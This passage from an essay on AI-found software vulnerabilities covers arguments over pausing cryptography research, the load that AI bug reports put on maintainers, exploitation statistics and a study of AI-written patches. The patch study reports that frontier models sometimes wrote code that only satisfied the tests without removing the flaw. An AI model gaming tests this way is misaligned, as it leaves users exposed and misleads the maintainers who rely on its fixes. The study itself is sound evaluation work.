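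In her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing legitimate research. She favours careful disclosure, but says nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a slowdown won't stop adversaries from making similar ones. The joint statement cites her and adds that people come to trust cryptographic methods that survive repeated attempts to break them.

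Two companies finding weaknesses separately is some evidence for Goldwasser's view, although they may not have found the same ones. Her argument is stronger on whether adversaries will find such weaknesses than on when. If a pause delayed them by a year, many organisations could use that time to switch. But a pause would delay adversaries only if they depend on stealing or copying American work, and it would also delay the warnings that persuade organisations to switch. The companies have a commercial interest in continuing, but Goldwasser could still be right.

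A cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quoted in July thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already changing its cryptography and could still drop a new method that turned out to be weak. This is a good reason to keep attacking new methods, but it applies less to old ones, which everybody should be replacing anyway.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI companies and others argued in an open letter in August 2026 that AI gives defenders a chance to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their name for this chance, "the defenders' window". Their argument depends on the flaws being fixed, because a flaw that testers find but nobody fixes is no less dangerous to users than before, and it is now also on a list that somebody could steal or leak.

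Suppose a project's maintainers can fix ten flaws a month. Sending them 100 reports a month doesn't get more flaws fixed than sending the ten most serious, and the extra 90 make those ten harder to spot. But delaying a report wastes some of the effort of finding and checking the flaw if maintainers patch it first. By September, Garrity had found 18 such cases in Anthropic's ledger.

Attackers have made little use of the Glasswing flaws so far. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that private reporting worked. The count also can't include flaws that are still secret.

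AI could eventually do more of the repairs too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of using the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Few passed. The models often fixed only part of the problem, or added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small and difficult, and newer models may do better, but for now skilled people still have to check the patches.

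More careful checking before reporting would help. Cornelißen's own small project verifies every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Comparing that with Glasswing's 12% makes the project look better than it should, since 120 reports to 15 projects are far easier to handle than thousands. Anthropic also recognizes that maintainers can handle only so many reports, and its new policy is to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of them.

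A developer that only wants to measure a model's hacking ability can test it mostly on flaws that are already fixed, then confirm the result on a few current programs whose maintainers have agreed to take part. Searching for thousands of new flaws is a defensive project, and its budget should include paying people to check the findings and write the patches.
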